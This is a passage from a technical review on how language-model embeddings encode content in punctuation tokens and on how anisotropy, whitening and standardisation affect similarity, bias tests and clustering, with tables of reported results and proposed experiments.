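Chen and colleagues tested more directly whether separators carry content by hiding a sentence in a long text and asking about it. Their model could usually find the answer even when the sentence's words had dropped out of the window, whereas the version without separators could not. But in the Llama test, they kept full attention in the first two and last two layers, so the sentence's words were still available there and the model didn't have to rely on the separators alone.

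### Setting vectors to zero

Researchers can also leave the text intact and set a token's vector to zero in one layer. In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) did this in BERT, controlling for the number of tokens. They selected what they call repelling tokens. The closer another vector in the text is in direction to a repelling token's vector, the shorter it tends to be. In the early layers of BERT and four decoders, most repelling tokens are function words.

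They fine-tuned one copy of BERT to label parts of speech and another to classify sentiment. Both were more than 90% accurate before any tokens were zeroed. The table shows their accuracy in percent after zeroing either the strong repelling tokens or the same number of random ones.

| Layer | Parts of speech, random tokens | Parts of speech, repelling tokens | Sentiment, random tokens | Sentiment, repelling tokens |
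|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0 | 6.8 | 77.9 | 61.1 |
| 2 | 78.5 | 11.3 | 83.8 | 80.8 |
| 3 | 85.8 | 42.7 | 89.6 | 81.8 |

The repelling tokens matter much more for parts of speech than for sentiment, which fits the view that function words mainly help a model with grammar. But a tagging accuracy of 6.8% is probably worse than giving every token the most common label, so zeroing seems to have disrupted the whole computation rather than just removing some information. The method also selects tokens by geometry instead of word class, so it can zero content words too.

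Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, zeroed punctuation in three decoders they had fine-tuned on a reasoning task. A typical prompt is "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?", and the answer is true, false or unknown. They call full stops and question marks necessary in a layer if zeroing them there ruins accuracy, and sufficient if accuracy stays high when everything else is zeroed.

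Punctuation marks were both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, in one of the 24 layers of a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters, and in none of the layers of a Gemma model with two billion. They were sufficient but not necessary in three of Gemma's layers.

In GPT-2, the five layers are the last five, and in them the question mark alone is enough. This may have little to do with punctuation, because the question mark is the last token of the prompt and a decoder used as a classifier normally takes its answer from the last token. If these models work this way, zeroing that token in the last layer would destroy the answer even if the token were a noun. The result would then show only that the relevant information had reached the end of the prompt by the eighth layer. Repeating the experiment with prompts that end in a word would test this explanation.

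Chauhan and colleagues found that accuracy collapsed when they zeroed only the full stops in GPT-2's first five layers. This is odd in the fifth layer, where the question mark is sufficient by itself and was still present. They suspected that the other tokens "dilute" the question mark. To test this, they kept the question mark, zeroed the full stops, and restored between one in 15 and four in five of the other tokens. Accuracy fell as they restored more tokens.

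Restoring a token adds correct information about the problem, so missing information can't explain this drop. It probably happens because the later layers can't handle a mixture of ordinary and zero vectors. A model may therefore fail after zeroing even if the zeroed tokens stored nothing it needed. Chauhan and colleagues also didn't zero an equal number of words for comparison.

### Swapping vectors between sentences

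Swapping replaces a vector with one from another text that the model has processed, rather than with a zero vector. Chauhan and colleagues used one prompt beginning "Dave is nice." and another beginning "Ben is purple." They replaced the vector of the first full stop in the Dave prompt with the one from the Ben prompt, in one layer at a time, then asked "Is Ben purple?" Some of their questions tested whether the old information was gone, and others tested whether the new information had arrived.

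In DeepSeek, just over 20% of the answers fitted the other prompt when the first sentence's full stop was swapped in an early layer. The share jumped to about 60% at layer 4 and then fell back to 20%. It also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, while the swap had little effect in Gemma. Swapping the sentence's words instead worked well in the earliest layers, but much less well by layer 4 in GPT-2 and DeepSeek. These two models apparently copy some of a sentence's content to its full stop within the first few layers.

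This is stronger evidence than the zeroing experiments that full stops encode content. "Dave is nice." and "Ben is purple." have the same grammatical pattern, the same number of words and the same function word. If the full stop encoded only the sentence's structure, its vector would be nearly the same in both, and swapping it would not change the model's answers about Ben.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, had already found something similar for sentiment. They gave Pythia-2.8B stories in which, for example, John hates parties and Mary loves them. Both are invited to a gala, and the model has to complete "John feels very". They measured how much higher the model scored "nervous" than "excited", then swapped in vectors from a story with the opposite feelings. They kept the attention weights fixed so that the model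 couldn't attend to other tokens instead.

| Vectors swapped | Change in the model's preference |
|---|---|
| The phrases "John hates parties," and "Mary loves parties," | −75% |
| The words of these phrases, without the commas | −38% |
| The two commas only | −37% |

The two commas had about as much effect as all the words before them. In a version with full stops instead of commas, the effect of swapping the full stops rose from 0.29 times that of swapping the phrases when the story continued immediately to 1.15 times after 22 irrelevant tokens.

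Tigges and colleagues then used real film reviews that contained at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They had already found a single direction along which the model's vectors for positive and negative words differ.

| Intervention | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Sentiment direction removed from all tokens | 62% |
| Sentiment direction removed from commas only | 82% |
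| Whole vector of each comma replaced with the average comma | 81% |

Removing random directions from all tokens changed the results by less than 1%, but random directions are a weak control. The last two rows give a more informative comparison. Replacing every comma with the average comma erases the differences between commas in every direction, yet its effect was only one point larger than that of removing the sentiment direction. For this task, the model seems to have used little other information that distinguishes one comma from another. The experiments lack a control that removes the sentiment direction from an equal number of other tokens.

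Newer and larger models don't all move information from earlier words into a separator. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) studied how decoders prepare a rhyme by swapping vectors at the end of the first line of a couplet. In Gemma-3-27B, the swap worked at the last word in earlier layers and at the line break from about layer 30. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it worked at the last word and had almost no effect at the line break. Model size alone doesn't explain the difference.

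### Variance, recoverable information and use

Full stops can hold content even though their nearest neighbours share a sentence structure, because the experiments measure different things. Nearest neighbours depend mainly on the directions with the largest variance. A reconstruction score depends on what information a trained network can recover from a vector. A swap tests which information the model uses, by changing the vector and checking whether the output changes with it.

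A direction can have a large variance and hold little information. Let S be the variance that some property of the sentence, such as its topic, causes along a direction, and let N be the variance from everything else. If both follow a normal distribution and are independent, the direction holds

I = ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits

of information about the property. With S = 16 and N = 16, the variance is 32 and I is 0.5 bits. With S = 0.5 and N = 0.01, the variance is only 0.51 but I is 2.8 bits. The first direction contributes 63 times as much to the average squared distance, while the second holds more than five times as much information about the topic.

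A model can use directions with little variance, because its learned matrices can amplify them and suppress directions with more. The embedding of the full stop in "A man is crying." could therefore be closest to those of full stops from sentences with the same pattern, and still pass on information about "man" and "crying" along directions that hardly affect the distance.

This explanation is plausible but unproven. Tigges and colleagues don't report how much the commas vary along the sentiment direction, so the variation could be large or small. The evidence for structural neighbours is also strongest in BERT and RoBERTa, which are encoders, whereas the reconstructions and swaps used decoders. Part of the apparent conflict may come from this difference. However, Vallisa and colleagues could predict the topic of a medical abstract from function words alone in two newer encoders, so such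 tokens can carry content in encoders too.

The choice of vectors also affects what the dominant directions encode. Tigges and colleagues wrote short film reviews from a single template, varying only an adjective and a verb. In GPT-2's first layer, the first principal component of the adjectives' vectors was close to the sentiment directions that four other methods found, with cosine similarities of 0.80 to 0.95. Sentence structure couldn't dominate because it never varied. In the 2021 neighbour test, by contrast, the full stops came from 200 groups of sentences with different structures.

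Structure and content may not have separate directions. McCoy and colleagues replaced a model's vectors with ones computed from a formula that binds each word to its role, and the model's output changed little. If full stops store sentences in this form, the vectors for "doctor as subject" and "doctor as object" can point in different directions. Deleting the directions that distinguish subjects from objects could then also delete some of the information about who did what.

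### A test that varies structure and content separately

To find out where the content lies, one could vary structure and content independently and examine the same full stops in all three ways. Four sentences show the design:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Last night the critic loved the film. | Last night the critic hated the film. |
| Passive | The film was loved by the critic. | The film was hated by the critic. |

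"Last night" gives all four sentences the same number of words. A real test would need many critics, films and verbs. It would also need the same opening sentence before each text to supply a sink.

The vector x of each final full stop then splits into three parts:

x = m + d + r

Each full stop's embedding x can be written as m + d + r, where m is the mean over all the full stops, d is the part along their dominant directions, and r is the rest. Comparing nearest neighbours computed from x with those computed from r would show whether removing d makes full stops from sentences with the same structure less likely to be neighbours. Classifiers trained separately on d and r would show which part can be used to predict a sentence's structure and which its sentiment.

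To test which part the model itself uses, one could swap only d or only r between a positive and a negative sentence, keep the attention weights fixed as Tigges and colleagues did, and ask the model whether the critic liked the film. If the answer changes with r but not with d, the content the model uses lies in the smaller directions, and deleting the dominant ones leaves it intact. If the answer changes with d, the dominant directions hold content that deleting them would destroy. If it changes only when both are swapped, the model may store structure and content in combination. Repeating the swaps at the verb would show whether the result is specific to punctuation.

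Delisle and Tan's measurements can't replace this test, because they computed the first principal component from all tokens together, not from full stops alone.

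## Reading meaning from distances between embeddings

A full stop's vector can hold information about a sentence's content even when its distances to other vectors depend mainly on something else. The same can happen with any embedding, so a small distance is weak evidence of similar meaning until we know which directions produced it. A few coordinates, or even one unusual token, can change which texts count as similar. Spreading the vectors more evenly across directions sometimes helps, but it can also remove the information the user is looking for.

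### One to five coordinates out of 768

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine into one term for each coordinate i:

cos(x, y) = Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The cosine between two embeddings is a sum of terms, one for each coordinate, so averaging a term over many random pairs gives that coordinate's contribution to the typical cosine. They did this for 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, using GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, another model of the same size. In GPT-2's last layer, three of the 768 coordinates accounted for 97% of the average cosine. In one late layer of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for 99.6%. The largest contribution from any coordinate in word2vec was 3%.

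A coordinate's large contribution does little harm if the coordinate is nearly constant, because it raises all cosines by similar amounts. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore recalculated the cosines without the largest contributors and squared the correlation between the two sets. A value near 1 means the remaining coordinates reproduce the original differences between pairs.

| Last layer or model | Largest contributor removed | Three largest removed |
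|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| BERT | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| RoBERTa | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| XLNet | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| word2vec | 1.00 | 0.99 |

In XLNet, removing one coordinate produces similarities that are almost unrelated to the original ones. The paper also gives figures for removing five coordinates, but in every contextual model they are identical to those for removing three. This may be a copying error, so it is unclear whether three or five coordinates are needed for the full effect.

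The dominant coordinates had much less influence on what the models predicted. Setting them to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the predicted probabilities. But Macocco and colleagues later found that some larger decoders lose a lot of accuracy without their outlier dimensions.

The coordinates with the highest variance were highly sensitive to full stops and to the first token of a text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the average cosine similarity between the first tokens of different texts was above 0.99, compared with 0.62 and 0.56, respectively, for tokens elsewhere. In GPT-2, the cause is probably the massive activation at the first token. RoBERTa normally puts the same special token before every text, so its result may come from comparing copies of that token.

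### Standardising each coordinate

The remedy that worked best for Timkey and van Schijndel was to standardise every coordinate:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of coordinate i over a collection of vectors. After standardization, each coordinate has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so none can dominate just because its values are large.

They tested the remedy on 4,577 pairs of words that people had rated for similarity or relatedness. Each word's vector was an average over its occurrences in 200 to 500 sentences. Standardising brought the cosines closer to the human ratings in all layers except the early layers of BERT. It also removed an apparent decline in quality towards the last layer. The late layers had kept the information about word meaning, but the raw cosines did not reflect it.

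Other treatments were less reliable. Subtracting the mean alone didn't help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the largest coordinates also vary widely. After global removal of seven components, the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 agreed poorly with the ratings. Removing one component worked better in RoBERTa, but no number of components made a significant difference in GPT-2's last layer.

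Standardising can't have helped by weakening sentence structure, because these word vectors contained little of it. Each vector is an average over hundreds of sentences, which cancels most of what is specific to any one sentence.

Standardising also leaves in place any dominant direction that runs diagonally across the coordinates. For example, the points (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have a variance of 5 in both coordinates, so standardising divides both by the same number and the cloud keeps its shape. The variance along the diagonal through (3, 3) is still nine times that along the other diagonal. Whitening would make the two variances equal, because it rescales the principal components instead of the coordinates.

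### Whitening before a bias test

Researchers also use cosines to measure social bias. The word-embedding association test takes two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant words A and unpleasant words B, and calculates a score for each target word w:

s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

It then compares two sets of target words X and Y, for example European-American and African-American names:

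d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y)

A positive d means X is closer to the pleasant words than Y is. To judge significance, one reshuffles the names between X and Y many times and counts how often the difference exceeds the real one.

Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, ran ten standard versions of the test on seven models, with the original vectors and after whitening. They estimated the whitening from Wikipedia text rather than from the test words. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance and 10 gained it. Some changed sign:

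| Model | Target words | Attribute words | d before | d after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Musical instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | −0.87 | 1.05 |
| GPT-2 | Mental diseases, physical diseases | Temporary, permanent | −0.01 | 1.55 |
| GloVe | European-American names, African-American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| SimCSE (BERT) | Mathematics, arts | Male, female | 0.47 | 1.18 |
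| SimCSE (RoBERTa) | Musical instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.47 | 0.15 |

SimCSE trains a model to give similar texts similar vectors. With GPT-2's original vectors, weapons scored as more pleasant than musical instruments, which is unlikely to reflect how people write about them.

Ono and colleagues suggest that a very uneven space squeezes all cosines into such a narrow range that real associations are no longer significant. The simplest version of this explanation fails, because if every cosine c becomes k + mc, with m positive, then k cancels in s, m cancels in d, and the reshuffling gives the same answer. Whitening can change a result only by changing which words are relatively close to each other. This may be why the average cosine is a poor guide to which results will change. RoBERTa's average cosine was 0.95 and only one of its ten results changed status, while word2vec's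 was 0.06 and three changed.

It is harder to tell whether the whitened results are more accurate. For GPT-2 they probably are, because the correlation with human ratings of word pairs rose from 0.26 to 0.62 on one dataset. But on the STS benchmark, whitening lowered the correlation from 0.63 to 0.58 for BERT, from 0.84 to 0.79 for SimCSE based on BERT, and from 0.85 to 0.81 for SimCSE based on RoBERTa. Su and colleagues found that whitening helps BERT on this benchmark, so the effect seems to depend on the details, perhaps including the text used to estimate the whitening transformation.

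Eight of the 12 results that lost significance were about names and race. The original vectors may have exaggerated the association, or whitening may have shrunk the directions that carry it. Differences in word frequency could cause such an exaggeration. Suppose the first coordinate depends only on frequency and the second only on pleasantness. A common name has the vector (2, 0), a rare name (−2, 0), a pleasant word that is also common (1, 1), and a rarer unpleasant word (−1, −1). The common name then has a cosine of 0.71 with the pleasant word, and the rare name −0.71, although both names have a pleasantness of zero. Repeating the test with names of equal frequency would show whether this explains the race results.

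Some results may also have changed because they were close to the significance threshold. For BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and the SimCSE models, each word's vector is an average over at most 20 sentences, so a different sample would shift d slightly. Drawing new sentences without whitening and counting how many results change would give a baseline for the 22 changes.

### Sticky tokens

A single strange token in a text can also distort its similarities. *Sticking to the Mean*, published in July 2025, describes "sticky tokens", which pull the cosine between two sentences towards a value typical of the model. Let u be the average cosine between the tokens in the model's vocabulary. A token t is sticky if, for all tested sentence pairs s₁ and s₂,

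|cos(s₁, s₂ with t inserted eight times) − u| ≤ ε

whether the copies go at the start, at the end or in random places. The tolerance ε differs between models. The search covered 40 text embedding models and found 868 sticky tokens. In the smallest Sentence-T5 model, for example, the Romanian word "lucrarea" pulls similarities to about 0.8. About 7% of the sticky tokens are special tokens and 22% contain characters from outside the English alphabet. A few are punctuation, such as the semicolon in one SimCSE model.

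Inserting any token repeatedly into a short text will shift its embedding to some extent. With mean pooling, eight copies added to a five-token sentence make up 62% of the average. The study therefore compared sticky tokens with ordinary ones by inserting each kind into the texts of 15 benchmark tasks. The table shows the retrieval scores on SciFact, which pairs scientific claims with research abstracts.

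| Model | Original texts | Ordinary tokens inserted | Sticky tokens inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-T5 base | 45.8 | 44.6 | 26.8 |
| Instructor base | 57.9 | 57.7 | 43.5 |
| E5 base | 71.9 | 71.4 | 71.0 |
| SimCSE (BERT) | 33.9 | 33.7 | 29.9 |
| UAE-Large-V1 | 73.9 | 74.5 | 72.6 |

Across these five models and six of the tasks (three retrieval, three clustering), sticky tokens lowered scores by an average of 2.2 points more than ordinary tokens did. The problem is serious in some models and minor in others. Sentence-T5 accounts for 71% of the total difference, and without it the average falls to 0.8 points. In seven of the 30 comparisons, ordinary tokens lowered scores more than sticky ones did.

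The study conjectures that sticky tokens exist because embedding spaces are anisotropic, but the number of sticky tokens per model doesn't support this well. In gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, the average cosine similarity between vocabulary tokens is only 0.26, yet it has the most sticky tokens of any model, 103. SFR-Embedding-2_R has an average of 0.73 and two sticky tokens. Its vocabulary is about a fifth the size of gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct's, which explains only part of the gap.

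Attention is a more promising explanation. In the middle layers of the smallest Sentence-T5 model, the other tokens often put more than 0.4 of their attention weight on a sticky token. They put that much on an ordinary token less often. If this carries the sticky token's content into the vectors of all the other words, leaving the token out of the average won't remove its effect. One would have to remove the token from the text before running the model.

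### Calibrating fine-tuned models

The best-known evidence against making embedding spaces more even comes from Ding and colleagues, who found no consistent gains from enforcing isotropy while fine-tuning models. On nine language understanding tasks, they made 100 comparisons between a model calibrated for isotropy and its ordinary counterpart. The calibrated model did significantly better in two of them, about as many as one would expect by chance.

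One of their methods was the reversible mapping that had raised BERT's STS scores without fine-tuning. When BERT was fine-tuned on the STS benchmark, its correlation with human ratings was 80.9 without the mapping and 78.9 with it, a difference within the variation between runs. Like a trained classifier, a fine-tuned model can set the weight of each direction itself, so it has less to gain from a mapping that evens out the space.

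The most forceful method, which had lowered the quality of English–Romanian translation, did more harm on two other tasks. On a grammar task, it made each of the three models give the same answer to every question. In German–English translation, it lowered the BLEU score from 22.8 to 16.3.

These results are limited evidence about isotropy itself. Another of the methods penalises high cosines, but it left the measured isotropy unchanged in translation and summarisation, so its lack of effect on those tasks doesn't show whether isotropy matters. The forceful method did change isotropy, but it may have done harm by interfering with training in other ways. The safest conclusion is that these three methods aren't worth using on fine-tuned models.

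In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small decoders with different batch sizes, learning rates and amounts of data, then checked whether the geometry of the output matrix predicted performance. I(W), the average cosine and a measure of how many directions the matrix uses all failed to predict it reliably. Larger batches made the matrix use more directions but didn't always improve performance. The study is mainly about output matrices, and its models have at most 75 million parameters outside their embedding matrices, so it is only indirect evidence about contextual embeddings in large models.

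### Clustering texts in an uneven space

Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023), in *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?*, tested the effect of isotropy on clustering, which depends directly on distances. They clustered the BERT and RoBERTa vectors of documents from five collections, including one of BBC news stories, and measured how well the clusters matched the documents' topics. They did this with the original vectors, the first ten principal components, those ten components after whitening, and ten dimensions computed with UMAP, a method designed to keep each point near its original neighbours.

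Whitening made the space much more even and improved the clusters, but UMAP improved them more while usually making the space less even. Across 80 combinations of model, layer choice, collection and treatment, the correlations between evenness (isotropy) and clustering quality were all between −0.15 and 0.07. This held even for a cosine-based version of k-means, which one would expect to suffer most in an uneven space.

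Whitening and UMAP both improved the clusters but moved isotropy in opposite directions, so their effects partly cancel in the correlation. A correlation near zero is therefore consistent with the treatments having an effect, but it means that users can't use an isotropy score to predict which treatment will give better clusters.

### The proof that clusters and isotropy conflict

Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh, in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, give a mathematical reason why good clusters and an even space rarely go together. They start from the fact that the variance along each principal component i can be written in terms of the differences between pairs of vectors:

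Vᵢ = (1 / 2n²) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

The sum runs over all pairs of the n vectors. The IsoScore is high when the variances V₁, V₂, … are nearly equal, so they maximise the cosine between the list of variances and a list of ones. With D dimensions, this cosine is

(V₁ + V₂ + … + V_D) / (√D ‖V‖)

The numerator grows with the squared distances between all pairs of vectors. Mickus and colleagues conclude that isotropy requires every pair to be far apart. Good clusters require the opposite for vectors in the same cluster. They measure this with the silhouette score, which for each vector is

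(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b the average distance to the nearest other cluster.

The argument leaves out the denominator, so it doesn't hold in general. Doubling all distances multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by four, which leaves the score unchanged. Four tight clusters of equal size around (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) are also a counterexample. Their silhouette score is close to 1, but the variance is the same in every direction, so the IsoScore is also 1.

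The conflict still exists when there are far fewer clusters than dimensions, as in most practical cases. If k clusters shrink to single points, all the variance lies along at most k − 1 directions, and the IsoScore can't exceed (k − 2)/(D − 1). This limit is 0.03 for 27 clusters in 768 dimensions, and 0 for two clusters.

Their experiments fit this narrower claim. The researchers adjusted sentence or word vectors step by step to make four classification tasks easier for a linear classifier. As the clusters became clearer, the IsoScore fell, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.98. Two of the tasks had only two or three classes.

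The same reasoning shows when removing dominant directions is harmful. In a collection that is half football reports and half tax law, the first principal component may well separate the two subjects. Removing it would bring the two groups together, making it harder to sort the documents by subject. It could help someone who wants to rank the football reports by similarity, because the difference between the subjects is irrelevant to that task.

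### Embedding models trained for similarity

Most search engines now compare vectors from models trained to place related texts close together, rather than from plain language models. In some models trained this way, the unevenness of the vectors depends on the task. Tsukagoshi and Sasano studied models that take an instruction along with the text, such as a request to represent it for retrieval. They ran the same 10,000 Wikipedia texts through each model with different instructions and computed the IsoScore of the resulting embeddings.

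| Instruction for | gte-Qwen2 | E5-mistral | SFR-Embedding-2_R | Multilingual E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.019 |
| Clustering | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.014 | 0.041 |
| Search queries | 0.078 | 0.076 | 0.112 | 0.175 |
| STS | 0.078 | 0.044 | 0.053 | 0.140 |

For gte-Qwen2, the classification score is equivalent to using about 20 of 3,584 dimensions evenly, and the STS score to using about 280. This fits the idea that sorting texts into a few classes needs only a few directions, while ranking them by similarity needs finer distinctions. Tsukagoshi and Sasano also found that gte-Qwen2 scored 76.3 on classification with only the first two coordinates of each vector, slightly more than E5-large scored with all 1,024.

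The low isotropy under classification instructions is therefore probably a result of training rather than a fault. Evening out such a space would amplify hundreds of directions that the model has made small for this task. Removal is risky after this kind of training even when the vectors are meant for comparing similarity. Ono and colleagues found that whitening lowered the STS scores of both SimCSE models they studied, and Hämmerl and colleagues found that similar treatments helped a multilingual Sentence-BERT little or not at all. Treatments that improve a plain BERT or GPT-2 should therefore be tested before they are used on a trained embedding model.

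### Four checks

One can check whether a high cosine reflects similar meaning by comparing it with the cosines of sentences that share only their structure. Ethayarajh subtracted the average cosine of random words, but random pairs usually differ in structure as well as meaning. A stricter baseline keeps the structure of the second sentence and replaces its content words with unrelated ones. If two sentences have a cosine of 0.82, while random pairs average 0.60 and pairs matched for structure average 0.78, then similarity in meaning accounts for at most a small part of the 0.22 excess over random pairs. Matched sentences also share their length and most of their function words. This was a weakness in the 2021 test, which tried to isolate syntax, but it helps here because the user wants to compare meaning and needs to rule out all of these other similarities.

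It also helps to report results separately for first tokens, punctuation, function words and content words. In GPT-2, first tokens had cosines above 0.99 with one another, so a nearest-neighbour search over all tokens would mostly match each first token with other first tokens. An average over the whole collection could hide this, since first tokens are a small share of a long text. For sentence vectors, leaving out one kind of token at a time shows how much each kind affects the ranking.

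Researchers should test any important conclusion with and without removing the dominant directions, and ideally after centring and standardising too. In the bias study, 22 of 70 results changed status after whitening, and Ono and colleagues recommend reporting both versions. A result that holds under every treatment doesn't depend on a few directions. If a result doesn't hold, the useful next step is to find out what the responsible direction encodes. Researchers could easily pick the version with the more welcome answer, especially in a bias audit, where a company might prefer the treatment that makes a bias disappear.

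The number of components to delete should be chosen on data not used in the final evaluation. Seven components were too many for RoBERTa's last layer in Timkey and van Schijndel's test, whereas Rajaee and Pilehvar settled on 25 for the same model with a different task, so no fixed rule covers both. Trying many values on the test data also makes the best one look better than it is. If 30 settings were equally good and their scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score would on average be about two points too high. In practice, the bias is smaller because all settings use the same sentences, which makes their errors correlated. A sound procedure is to estimate the mean and components on one set of texts, choose how many components to delete on a second, with zero as an option, and report the score on a third.

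### Splitting variance into word, class and context

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues took some of these precautions in *Everyone Was Right* (October 2026). They asked how much of a word's vector depends on the word, how much on its grammatical class, and how much on the combination of the two. They used words that occur in two classes, such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. They studied six decoders from two families, Pythia and one trained on the kind of text children encounter.

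They first divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that a few extreme coordinates wouldn't determine the result. For each word i in each class c, they then averaged the vectors over all contexts and split the average into four parts:

M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

μ is the overall mean, α(i) is what the word adds in both classes, and β(c) is what the class adds for all words. γ(i, c) is what remains, such as anything specific to "walk" as a verb.

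With only ten or twenty occurrences per word and class, chance differences between contexts could look like a real γ. To avoid this, Houghton and colleagues divided the occurrences into two halves and estimated γ from each. If the estimates are γ + e₁ and γ + e₂ with independent errors, then on average

(γ + e₁) · (γ + e₂) = ‖γ‖²

because the terms that contain errors average to zero. The squared length of a single estimate would be too large by the average of ‖e‖². They checked the method on artificial vectors and found that when γ was really zero, it reported an effect in only about one case in twenty.

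In the language models, the variance across individual occurrences split as follows:

| Source of variation | Share across models and tests |
|---|---|
| Word | 19–38% |
| Class | 1–3% |
| Combination of word and class | 2–8% |
| Context | 56–72% |

The class had only a small share but was still hard to remove. Houghton and colleagues deleted the direction that separates nouns from verbs in general, then trained a classifier for each word on what was left. In the largest Pythia model, these classifiers still distinguished noun uses from verb uses with 94% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Deleting one direction known to encode a grammatical property may therefore leave most of the property in place.

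The shares apply to standardised vectors. In the raw vectors, a few extreme coordinates could account for much of the variance, and the split might look quite different. Anyone who ranks texts by the cosine between raw vectors should therefore split the variance of those vectors too.

The same method could be used on full stops, with sentence pattern in place of the word and sentence topic in place of the class. Each pattern would have to occur with each topic in many different sentences. The result would show how much of the variation among full stops is due to pattern and how much to topic. Repeating the calculation after removal would show which had shrunk more.
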